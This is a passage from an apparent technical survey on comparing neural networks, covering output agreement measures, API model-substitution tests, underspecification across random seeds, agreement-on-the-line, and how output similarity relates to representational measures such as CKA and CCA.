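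Other tests use more information. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a local copy of the claimed model to score a service's response, then checks where that score ranks among the scores of the copy's own responses. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. *DiFR* (2025) points out that this test and the MMD test check only whether outputs fit a distribution, without using a shared sampling seed. If two identical models use the same random numbers to choose their tokens, they should produce the same text apart from small numerical errors, so exact matching becomes informative again.

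Temperature is also a problem when a provider's settings are unknown. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, treats temperature, repetition penalties and default instructions as legitimate choices, and tests only for responses from another model. It scores how unlikely each response is under the claimed model, fits one temperature to the whole batch, and counts the responses that remain highly unlikely. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test's median power was 0.99 across 16 settings. Adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests had zero power once their thresholds allowed for the same choices.

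These results come from a company testing its own method, which did not always work. In one setting it failed to detect the previous version of the claimed model at a 10% substitution rate and had a power of only 0.07 at 25%. Still, the comparison shows that a test's result depends on what counts as the same model. A change of temperature matters to someone who wants identical outputs, but not to someone checking which weights produced them.

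### Choosing a yardstick

| Question | Suitable measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Would replacing the model change the answers? | Disagreement rate | Near-ties count as much as confident reversals |
| Do the models make the same mistakes? | κ, or CAPA if the wrong answer matters | Unequal accuracy and shared difficulty |
| Would decisions based on confidence change? | Total variation or JSD, without rescaling | Large values may involve no change of label |
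| Do the models weigh the classes alike, apart from overall confidence? | JSD after fitting a temperature | The fitted temperature should be reported too |
| Has a student copied its teacher? | Label agreement and KL | Compare with a student of another teacher |
| Do two services produce the same distribution of text? | MMD or a rank test | Sampling settings, and low power for small changes |
| Do two systems give equivalent answers? | Agreement in meaning | Self-disagreement and errors by the judge |

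For grounding by prediction, the choice between hard labels and full probabilities can favour one representational measure over another. In ReSi, Klabunde and colleagues give JSD as an example of an output measure for this purpose. Suppose we double all activations in a network's final hidden layer and leave the readout weights unchanged. If the readout adds no constants, every logit doubles, which is the same as setting T = 0.5. CKA between the original and the altered network is 1 and the disagreement rate is 0, but JSD is positive. CKA therefore agrees with the disagreement rate but not with JSD. A measure that is sensitive to scale, such as Procrustes distance without normalisation, would agree with JSD instead.

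When networks differ only in seed, JSD can reveal variation that the few changed labels are too noisy to show, because every input contributes a graded difference rather than a 0 or 1. But if part of that variation is in confidence, a similarity measure that ignores scale can't be expected to track it. Correlating the measure with disagreement, with JSD, and with JSD after fitting a temperature would show how much of the result depends on confidence.

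## Agreement on inputs unlike the training data

The disagreement rate, κ and JSD can take very different values for the same models when the inputs change. Competent models mostly agree on ordinary test data, even when they rely on different features. Out-of-distribution inputs can reveal those differences.

### Two cues that usually coincide

Suppose two classifiers tell cows from camels. Classifier A goes by the animal's shape, and classifier B by whether the background is grass or sand. In the training data, 98% of cows stand on grass and 98% of camels on sand. If A always reads the shape correctly, the two classifiers disagree on exactly the images where shape and background indicate different animals.

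Suppose also that each classifier has a single hidden unit, whose activation is 1 if the classifier's cue indicates a cow and −1 if it indicates a camel. With equal numbers of cows and camels, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' activations.

| Test images | B's accuracy | Disagreement | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 98% | 2% | 0.92 |
| Backgrounds assigned at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
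| Every animal on the unusual background | 0% | 100% | 1 |

Each row correctly describes the same two classifiers on a different set of inputs. CKA is 1 in the last row because one unit's activations are the exact negatives of the other's, and CKA ignores reflections. Internal similarity therefore also depends on the inputs, and it need not rise or fall with agreement.

An ordinary test set may contain too few conflicts to reveal the difference. If the cues conflict in 2% of images, a test set needs 149 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one conflict. If the rate is one in 1,000, it needs 2,995. If the cues never conflict, no number of images from that source will distinguish A from B.

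### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found this kind of difference among models that looked almost identical. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the readout's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

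On 9,815 held-out MNLI examples, the accuracy of the 100 models ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. Two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 models were right on 6,526 examples and all were wrong on 526. The average disagreement of 6.9% is about 0.43 times the error rate, compared with 0.65 to 1.07 times for the networks that Summers and Dinneen trained from scratch. The shared pretrained weights may explain part of this difference, although the tasks also differ.

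The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built around three shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The models' accuracy on the examples where this shortcut fails was as follows.

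| Construction | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy alone shows that some of these models often disagree. If one model gets 0% of the swapped sentences right and another gets 66%, they must disagree on at least 66% of them. On passives, however, no model exceeded 4% accuracy, so any two agreed on at least 92% of the examples, nearly always on the wrong answer.

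An overall HANS score would have hidden much of this variation. On examples where the shortcuts give the right answer, every model scored at least 93% in all three categories. Across all the examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. If HANS's six main categories count equally, that 50-point gap changes the overall score by only about 8 points.

The difference in behaviour also corresponds to a difference in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work in which Juneja and colleagues divided the same 100 models by their success on the word-overlap examples and by their region of weight space. Both divisions gave essentially the same two groups, and each group had its own low-loss region.

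### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treated such results as a general problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training source. A choice as arbitrary as the random seed can then determine how the resulting model behaves on data from other sources.

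One of their examples uses an epidemic model instead of a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A model with β = 0.3 and D = 5 has the same growth rate, 0.1 per day, as one with β = 0.15 and D = 20, so the two fit the early data equally well. But by the standard formula for the peak, the first predicts that at most 6% of the population will be infected at once, and the second predicts 30%.

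For image classification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNets that differed only in seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They tested both groups on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The last column below divides the disagreement rate by the average error.

| Networks | Test images | Accuracy | Disagreement | Ratio |
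|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer ResNet | ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 0.66 |
| 50-layer ResNet | ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 0.69 |
| BiT | ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 0.46 |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | 0.53 |

Disagreement rose sharply on ObjectNet, but the ratio hardly changed. The networks disagreed more often, mainly because they made more errors. Part of the rise came from the choice of classes. On ImageNet photographs of the 113 classes it shares with ObjectNet, disagreement was already 24.5% for the ResNets and 9.4% for BiT.

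The spread in accuracy is better evidence of underspecification. The standard deviation of accuracy across ResNets was 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images, and accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict accuracy on the pixelated images. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT models to judge how similar two sentences are. The models performed about equally well on the standard test, but the correlation between each model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

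Some of the spread between seeds is sampling noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its spread came from real differences between runs. D'Amour and colleagues checked for sampling noise on ObjectNet and found more variation between networks than randomly distributed errors would produce. Sampling noise can't plausibly explain a range of 0% to 66% on HANS either.

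Underspecification differs from a fault in the training data that pushes every model towards the same shortcut. If most training photographs of cows had grass behind them and the animals' shapes were hard to make out, every seed might produce a classifier that relies on the background. These classifiers would all fail on cows in the desert and would agree with one another on those images.

### Newer language models

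Language models trained from different random seeds agree more on some words than on others, even within ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between models' next-token probabilities during training. The models first became much more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. The smaller models never completed this last step. Frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", converged faster and more reliably than rare words and content words. Average agreement over all tokens can therefore be high while the models still differ on the words that carry most of the meaning.

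Models trained with different seeds can also agree on one aspect of behaviour and differ on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model meant to reason in Greek. All three reasoned in Greek every time and at similar length, but the share of responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found more stability across seeds. It tested whether language models give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical counterpart. For each combination of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up, the researchers converted accuracy to a score from 0 to 1 and took the gap between the highest and lowest scores among three seeds. The median gap was 0.020, and 90% of gaps were no larger than 0.160. But the score is designed to compress differences below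 chance, so accuracies of 0% and 50% are only 0.07 apart, and it would have hidden much of the spread on HANS. Seeds with equal accuracy may also have been right on different sentences.

Models from different developers can agree on clear cases and disagree on borderline ones. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), four language models judged whether a program could check a requirement or whether that needed judgement. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear examples, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on 231 requirements from regulatory texts. Part of this drop reflects instability within each model. After a small, fixed change of wording, Claude Opus reversed 33% of its borderline labels and GPT-4o reversed 44%, compared with 5% and 7% on control items.

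The regulatory requirements are ambiguous, but they may still resemble the training data. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial language model was trained on, so they often can't tell whether an input is out-of-distribution for it. Describing what such a test's inputs contain is safer than calling them out-of-distribution.

### When agreement follows a line

If disagreement rises mainly because errors do, agreement on unfamiliar inputs may add little to what accuracy already shows. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a striking regularity of this kind. Earlier work had shown that, across many models, accuracy on new inputs often lies close to a straight line when plotted against accuracy on familiar ones:

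Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new inputs) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar inputs) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Baek and colleagues replaced each model's accuracy with the agreement between two models, which is 1 minus their disagreement rate. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same a and b. In the table, R² is the share of variation the line accounts for.

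| New inputs | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife camera images (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

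Researchers can fit the agreement line on unlabelled images and use it to predict accuracy. For a network with 90% accuracy on clear CIFAR-10 images, the agreement line predicts 81% accuracy on foggy ones, while the accuracy line gives 80%. A refined version of this method had an average error between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points on seven of the eight image sets where the line held, and 3.9 on the eighth. It was off by about 5 points on the last two sets in the table, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely.

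This limits what agreement on unfamiliar inputs can add to grounding by prediction. If two networks' agreement on clear images largely determines their agreement on foggy ones, a measure that tracks agreement on clear images will also track agreement on foggy ones. Any extra information is in how far a pair falls from the line relating the two, and finding it would require comparing pairs with the same agreement on familiar inputs.

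The line is still compatible with the spread on HANS. Baek and colleagues fitted most of their lines to at least 150 models of widely varying accuracy. Such a line can have an R² near 1 even if pairs with the same agreement on familiar inputs differ somewhat on new ones. The 100 BERT models had nearly identical MNLI accuracy, so a line relating MNLI accuracy to HANS accuracy could explain almost none of the variation between them. Unlike fog or new photographs, HANS was also designed to defeat particular shortcuts.

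The agreement line doesn't always match the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues found that the two differed for classifiers other than neural networks, such as random forests. In the mathematical model of *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023), the lines for disagreement and error share a slope but can have different intercepts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that with enough wrong labels in training and a misleading cue, models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. Stopping training before the models had memorised the wrong labels restored the usual upward trend.

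Calibration doesn't seem to determine whether agreement is useful. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), agreement ranked models by accuracy better on RxRx1, a set of cell images, than on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes (rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926), even though calibration was much worse on RxRx1.

### Models with the same pretrained weights

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the line can also fail when models share most of their weights. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, GPT-2 and OPT many times, varying the readout's starting weights, the order of the data or the subset of data used. Agreement followed the accuracy line reliably only when the readout's starting weights varied. In the other two cases, models agreed almost as often on new inputs as on familiar ones, even where accuracy fell, so they must have made many of the same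 new mistakes.

The paper has no theory of why the readout's starting weights matter so much, but a simple case suggests one. Suppose a readout adds up two weighted features, and the second feature is always 0 in the training data. Gradient descent then never changes the second weight. If two readouts start with second weights of 3 and −3, they keep those weights and can give opposite answers on inputs where the second feature isn't 0. If both start at 3, changing the order of the training data won't make their second weights differ.

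Models fine-tuned from different language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, fell on a common line. Among pretrained models without fine-tuning, agreement did not reliably predict accuracy. Agreement between models with the same pretrained weights thus gives information that accuracy does not, but it may only show that the models have a common origin.

### Inputs built to force disagreement

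Instead of waiting for a test set to include a conflict, one can search for it. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images that one model confidently assigns to one class and a second model to another. To make model A see a 7 and model B a 3, they maximised

score = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that A gives to the presence of a 7. The models scored each class separately, so the probabilities didn't have to add up to 1. If A gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.05 to "3", while B gives 0.1 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. If both models are confident that they see a 7, the score is close to 0. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

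They compared nine models of handwritten digits in this way and asked 30 people to judge 720 of the resulting images and 100 ordinary ones. People can't agree with both models about a controversial image, so each answer counts against at least one of them. When both models had learned only to assign labels, the images usually looked meaningless to people, which counted against both. The model that best matched human judgements overall learns what images of each digit look like and classifies a new image by how well it fits each digit.

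The ranking changed on ordinary test digits, where that model predicted human responses less well than the models trained only to assign labels. In a second experiment with small photographs, a model trained both to classify images and to model their distribution did best overall. No model in either experiment predicted people's judgements as well as other people's judgements did.

A random test set measures how often two models disagree on a given kind of input but can miss rare conflicts, which a search can find without showing how common they are. Failing to find a controversial image is weak evidence that two models are alike, because the search may have got stuck. Golan and colleagues used only one trained copy of each model, so some conflicts may reflect the random seed rather than the type of model. Using such images to measure similarity would require knowing how easily the same search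 finds conflicts between two models trained the same way from different seeds.

A similar approach works for language models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tests twelve leading models on scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate principles that can't both be satisfied. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and strong divergence often indicated contradictions or gaps in the developers' written guidelines. The researchers designed the scenarios to create conflict, so this number doesn't show how often the models disagree in ordinary use.

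### Chance-level accuracy and the choice of inputs

Agreement becomes hard to interpret as accuracy approaches chance. Two models that guess independently among four options agree on 25% of questions, whatever they have learned elsewhere. If both always choose option A when they don't know the answer, they agree on every question, again with about 25% accuracy. κ doesn't solve this problem, since it would be 1 in the second case, where both models are right on the same questions.

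The misclassification agreement that Xu and colleagues used handles this case better, because its chance level depends on how often each model gives each answer among their shared errors:

expected = Σ (share of A's answers that are c) × (share of B's answers that are c)

If two models always choose option A, their expected agreement is 1, so agreement beyond chance can't be measured. This problem can affect real comparisons, such as the one in *PolyPythias* (2025), which used a similarly corrected κ to compare the multiple-choice answers of language models from different seeds. On the hardest tasks, all the models performed at chance. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) found a related effect in repeated trials of language-model agents. The trials agreed on the best action most readily when every action succeeded or every action failed.

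Accuracy far below chance can't come from guessing. The BERT models scored 0% to 4% on passives with two possible answers, so their agreement there shows a systematic error, though it doesn't identify the computation behind the error.

Even when accuracy is well above chance, whoever assembles the test set influences the result. If a share w of the inputs comes from one source and the rest from another, the overall disagreement rate is

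d = w × d₁ + (1 − w) × d₂

If two BERT models disagree on 6.9% of MNLI examples and 66% of swapped sentences, they disagree on 13% of a mix of the two with 10% swapped sentences, and on 36% of a mix with 50%. HANS contains the shortcuts its designers suspected, and a test built around other shortcuts might divide the same 100 models differently. For grounding by prediction, where out-of-distribution accuracy can also serve as the reference, it is therefore better to report results for each input set separately than to pool them.

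## Whether matching outputs require matching representations

A network's outputs depend only on its final hidden representation and its readout, so if two networks give different outputs for the same image, they must differ in at least one of these. Grounding by prediction relies on the assumptions that at least part of the difference is in the representation and that a good similarity measure should detect it. Pairs of networks whose outputs differ more should therefore receive lower similarity scores, and a rank correlation measures how closely the scores follow this pattern.

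The starting point is true of any network, but the assumption about the representation can fail. ReSi acknowledges that one can't be sure whether differences between outputs come from the classifier or the representation. It compares only networks that differ in training seed, to keep out other sources of variation, but the problem remains because a new seed usually changes the classifier's starting weights too.

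A good similarity measure may also fail to detect a difference in outputs. If we rotate a network's final hidden activations and leave its readout unchanged, the outputs change because the readout no longer fits the representation. But the rotated representation contains the same information as the old one, and CKA between the two is 1. Any measure that ignores rotations and compares only hidden layers will miss this mismatch.

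The argument does not establish its final step. Even if different outputs always came with different representations, a high rank correlation would also require similar outputs to come with similar representations. Two networks with the same outputs and very different hidden layers lower the correlation, even if the measure describes those layers correctly.

### Breaking the link in both directions

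A linear network with one hidden layer shows how easily such pairs arise. It multiplies an input x by a matrix W1 to get the hidden activations, then multiplies these by W2 to get the outputs. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W1 with Q·W1 and W2 with W2·Q⁻¹:

(W2·Q⁻¹)(Q·W1)x = W2·W1·x

The new network gives the same outputs as the old one for every possible input, but its hidden activations are Q·W1·x instead of W1·x.

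To see how much this can lower CKA, suppose the hidden layer has d uncorrelated units with mean zero and equal variance. Let Q multiply the first unit by s and leave the others alone. The formula for linear CKA then gives

CKA = (s² + d − 1) / √[d(s⁴ + d − 1)]

As s grows, this approaches 1/√d. The table below gives the values for 100 hidden units. The last column shows the average correlation between the two networks under canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the method behind PWCCA.

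| Stretch of one unit | CKA | Procrustes distance, after normalising | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 times | 0.80 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 30 times | 0.11 | 1.09 | 1 |
| Without limit | 0.10 | 1.34 | 1 |

The outputs are the same in every row. The largest possible Procrustes distance after normalising is 1.41, so two networks with identical behaviour can score as almost unrelated on both CKA and Procrustes. The example also works for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number, and dividing its outgoing weights by that number keeps the network's output the same.

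CCA passes this test because it is invariant to every invertible linear map, a property that Kornblith and colleagues warned against for wide layers. CCA doesn't help with the opposite failure, where the hidden layers match but the outputs don't.

That failure occurs, for example, when two networks share W1 but one has W2 where the other has −W2. Their representations are identical, so CKA is 1. But their class scores have opposite signs, so the class that one network ranks highest is the one the other ranks lowest, and the disagreement rate is 100%. A milder version is common in practice, because researchers often train several readouts for different tasks on one pretrained network.

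### When the task determines the representation

If weights can take any values, outputs and internal similarity hardly constrain each other. Training may restrict the weights more. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much it does so in linear networks with one hidden layer. They divided the weights that reach the lowest possible training error into four types, according to what else the weights minimise. In the table, "size" means the sum of squared entries, and the similarity matrix is the input-by-input matrix that CKA compares, here without centring.

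| Type of solution | What it also minimises | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solution | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solution | Size of the overall map W2·W1 | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solution | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W2 | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm solution | Size of W1 plus size of W2 | Unique |

Least-squares solutions restrict only the product W2·W1, so Q can still reshape the hidden layer. In the two minimum-norm types, stretching the hidden layer unevenly would increase the sum that the solution minimises, so Q can only rotate or reflect it. Rotations and reflections don't change the similarity matrix, so any two solutions of the same minimum-norm type have a CKA of 1.

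Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix also depends on the network's particular weights. One of their tasks was to place items in a hierarchy, with a random vector as the input for each item. Under the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar hidden activations. The minimum weight-norm solution gave a different matrix, which mixed the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs. Two networks can therefore have task-specific representations and the same outputs but still receive an imperfect similarity score. The two solutions give the same matrix if the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

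Braun and colleagues proved that a network does not need a task-specific representation to generalise well or to cope with noisy inputs. Test error and the effect of input noise depend only on the overall map W2·W1, and changing the hidden layer by Q does not alter this map. The effect of noise in the weights depends on more than this map, because the noise affects the two layers separately.

A network with one hidden unit illustrates this. The input is 1 and the target is 1, so any weights with w2·w1 = 1 are perfect. If we add independent noise with variance σ² to each weight, the expected squared error is

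σ²(w1² + w2²) + σ⁴

With σ = 0.1, the error is 0.02 if both weights are 1. If w1 = 10 and w2 = 0.1, the error is 1.00, as bad as always answering 0. If we add the noise to the input instead, the expected error is 0.01 in both cases. More generally, the expected loss under weight noise grows with the size of the hidden activations plus the size of W2. The minimum representation-norm solution minimises this sum, so the networks most robust to weight noise must have task-specific representations.

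Braun and colleagues then let the weights drift at random among solutions with the same outputs and compared the resulting hidden layers using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the similarity matrices of two networks. The correlations stayed constant between minimum-norm solutions but fluctuated unpredictably whenever either network was a least-squares solution. The researchers also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. Accuracy depended more on the types of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function, and some networks with different functions predicted each other well.

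To test whether similar freedom exists in nonlinear networks, they trained a network with 1,024 ReLU units on the MNIST digits. They then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants. The optimisation required the network to keep its predicted label for every training image, but the predicted probabilities could have changed, as could the predicted labels of new images.

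Braun and colleagues also altered networks without changing the function they compute, by rescaling hidden units, adding units with no outgoing weights, or duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes were enough to produce a task-agnostic similarity matrix. As in the linear case, the altered networks were no more sensitive to input noise than the originals, but adding noise to the weights raised their test error faster. Networks with duplicated units were less sensitive to weight noise than those with the other two changes, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

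These results show which representations are possible, but not which ones training produces. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent may favour solutions with small weights, which would explain why separately trained networks often have similar hidden layers. If so, grounding by prediction is easiest to defend for networks trained with the same recipe, since they are likely to reach the same type of solution. It is harder to defend for networks trained with different weight penalties, which can change the hidden layer without changing the outputs.

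### What full probabilities determine

The outputs of a softmax classifier can tell us more about its final hidden layer, provided that it has enough classes. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, build on an earlier result of this kind, which covers many classifiers and language models. Let f(x) be the M activations of the final hidden layer for input x, and let g(y) be the readout weights for class y. If the readout adds no constants, the class scores are the dot products f(x)·g(y), and softmax gives

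ln p(y|x) − ln p(y₀|x) = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)]

where y₀ is any class we choose as a reference. Now suppose that a second network, with activations f′ and weights g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. The left side is then the same for both networks, so the right side must be too. Taking M other classes gives M equations. If we write the weight differences as the columns of matrices L and L′, these equations become

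Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

and, if L is invertible, f(x) = A·f′(x) with a single matrix A for all inputs. The two representations are therefore the same up to a linear map. This property is called linear identifiability.

The result requires what Nielsen and colleagues call diversity. The weight differences must span all M dimensions, and so must the differences between activations. This requires at least M + 1 classes. An 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet has 512 final activations and 1,000 classes, so it can meet the condition. The same network trained on CIFAR-10 has ten classes, which give only nine independent equations for 512 activations, so its outputs leave at least 503 dimensions undetermined. The image classifiers in ReSi have 100 classes, which leaves at least 413 of this network's 512 dimensions undetermined. Language models are more likely to meet the condition because their vocabularies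 are usually much larger than their hidden layers. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens.

Even when diversity holds, A can be any invertible matrix, including the uneven stretch that lowered CKA to 0.1. Identical probabilities therefore guarantee a perfect score only under measures that are invariant to every invertible linear map. The guarantee also requires the probabilities to be identical for every class and every input, and two separately trained networks can't be expected to match that closely.

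### When nearly identical probabilities are not enough

Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks can have nearly identical output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, without having nearly equivalent representations. In their construction, both networks group the images of each class into a cluster, but they arrange the clusters in different orders.

We can follow the idea with four classes and two hidden units. Network A places its clusters on a circle of radius 1, in the order tabby, tiger cat, truck, ship. Network B uses the order tabby, truck, tiger cat, ship. In each network, the readout weights for a class point towards its cluster and have length ρ. Both networks predict the same class for every image, but they rank the other classes differently. For a picture of a tabby, A considers "truck" the least likely class, while B considers "tiger cat" the least likely. The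 KL divergence between the two networks is

KL = ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ))

| Length of readout weights, ρ | Probability of the predicted class | KL | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

Longer readout weights make both networks more confident, and the probabilities on which they differ shrink towards zero. KL divergence weights each difference by its probability, so the divergence shrinks too. The hidden activations don't change, and no linear map can turn one network's arrangement of clusters into the other's. In simulations by Nielsen and colleagues, KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the readout weights were lengthened, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001. The same construction shows that two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and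 still have very different representations.

They therefore designed a distance that does not discount improbable classes. For each class y, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation across inputs of the log-ratio ln p(y|x) − ln p(y₀|x). For two networks with probabilities p and q, the main term is

standard deviation across inputs of [ln p(y|x)/ψ_p(y) − ln q(y|x)/ψ_q(y)]

The distance takes the largest value over the classes, and compares inputs in the same way, with the roles of inputs and classes exchanged. It also compares the spreads ψ, with a small weight, so that only identical probabilities have a distance of zero. A drop in probability from one in a thousand to one in a million barely affects KL, but it changes the logarithm by 6.9 and can change this distance substantially. In the simulations, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while KL went to zero.

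Nielsen and colleagues proved that if this distance is at most ε, a corresponding measure of representational dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of hidden dimensions. The bound is informative only when 2Mε is below 1, which requires ε to be less than 0.25 with two hidden dimensions and less than about 0.001 with 512.

The dissimilarity measure of Nielsen and colleagues first multiplies f(x) by the readout's weight differences, which produces exactly the log-ratios in the equation above, and it treats the readout weights similarly. One could therefore calculate it from the output probabilities alone. This makes a guarantee possible, but not for CKA on the raw activations. If we stretch one hidden unit and adjust the readout to compensate, the new measure gives a distance of zero, but CKA can be as low as 1/√d. Nielsen and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the correct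 one, and they present the result as one pair of distances for which such a proof works.

They also looked for reordered clusters in trained networks. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a final hidden layer of only two dimensions, so that they could plot the clusters. "Truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one training run, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55.

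This shows that training can produce reordered clusters, but it is weaker evidence that networks with similar outputs can have them. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.13, more than between the students and teachers that Stanton and colleagues studied. The networks performed equally well, but their probabilities were not nearly identical. They also had only two hidden dimensions, far fewer than usual, which leaves little room for ten clusters to keep the same neighbours.

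In a second experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a plane by their angle from the centre. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had more similar probabilities, as measured by the new distance, and more similar representations, and both similarities varied less between seeds. The two similarities were related even where the bound was too loose to be informative. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the bound was always too loose. The theory also covers only the final hidden layer and the readout, since no comparable identifiability results exist for earlier layers.

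### Changes that the readout ignores

When a network has few classes, its hidden representation can change a lot without changing the outputs. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) studied how much such changes affect CKA. They took a representation, moved some of its points by a distance c in one direction, and compared the result with the original. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to that direction, the move doesn't change anything the network computes afterwards.

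As c increases, CKA approaches a limit that they calculated exactly. If only one of n points moves, the limit is

[1/(n − 1)] × (squared length of that point / average squared length) × √PR

PR is the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. It equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. With 10,000 images, a participation ratio of 25 and a point of typical length, the limit is about 0.0005. Moving a single image can therefore bring CKA close to zero, even if the other 9,999 stay in place.

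Davari and colleagues tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear classifier to its last hidden layer, then moved the points of one class without crossing the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly dropped to zero, although the same classifier still labelled over 90% of the points correctly in both. Moving a single point also lowered CKA drastically, but only when the point was moved far, so ordinary variation between images might not have this effect.

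*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports a similar test in which only 2% of the points were perturbed. With strong enough perturbations, CKA and two measures based on nearest neighbours fell almost to zero. The paper proposes measures that use only the order of similarities, and proves a bound for them that depends on the share of outliers but not on how far they move.

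Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce CKA values of their choosing. They measured CKA between every pair of layers in a network, which gives a map of values, and then retrained the network to change this map while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers as far as possible, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They also produced networks whose maps looked like a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracies above 85%.

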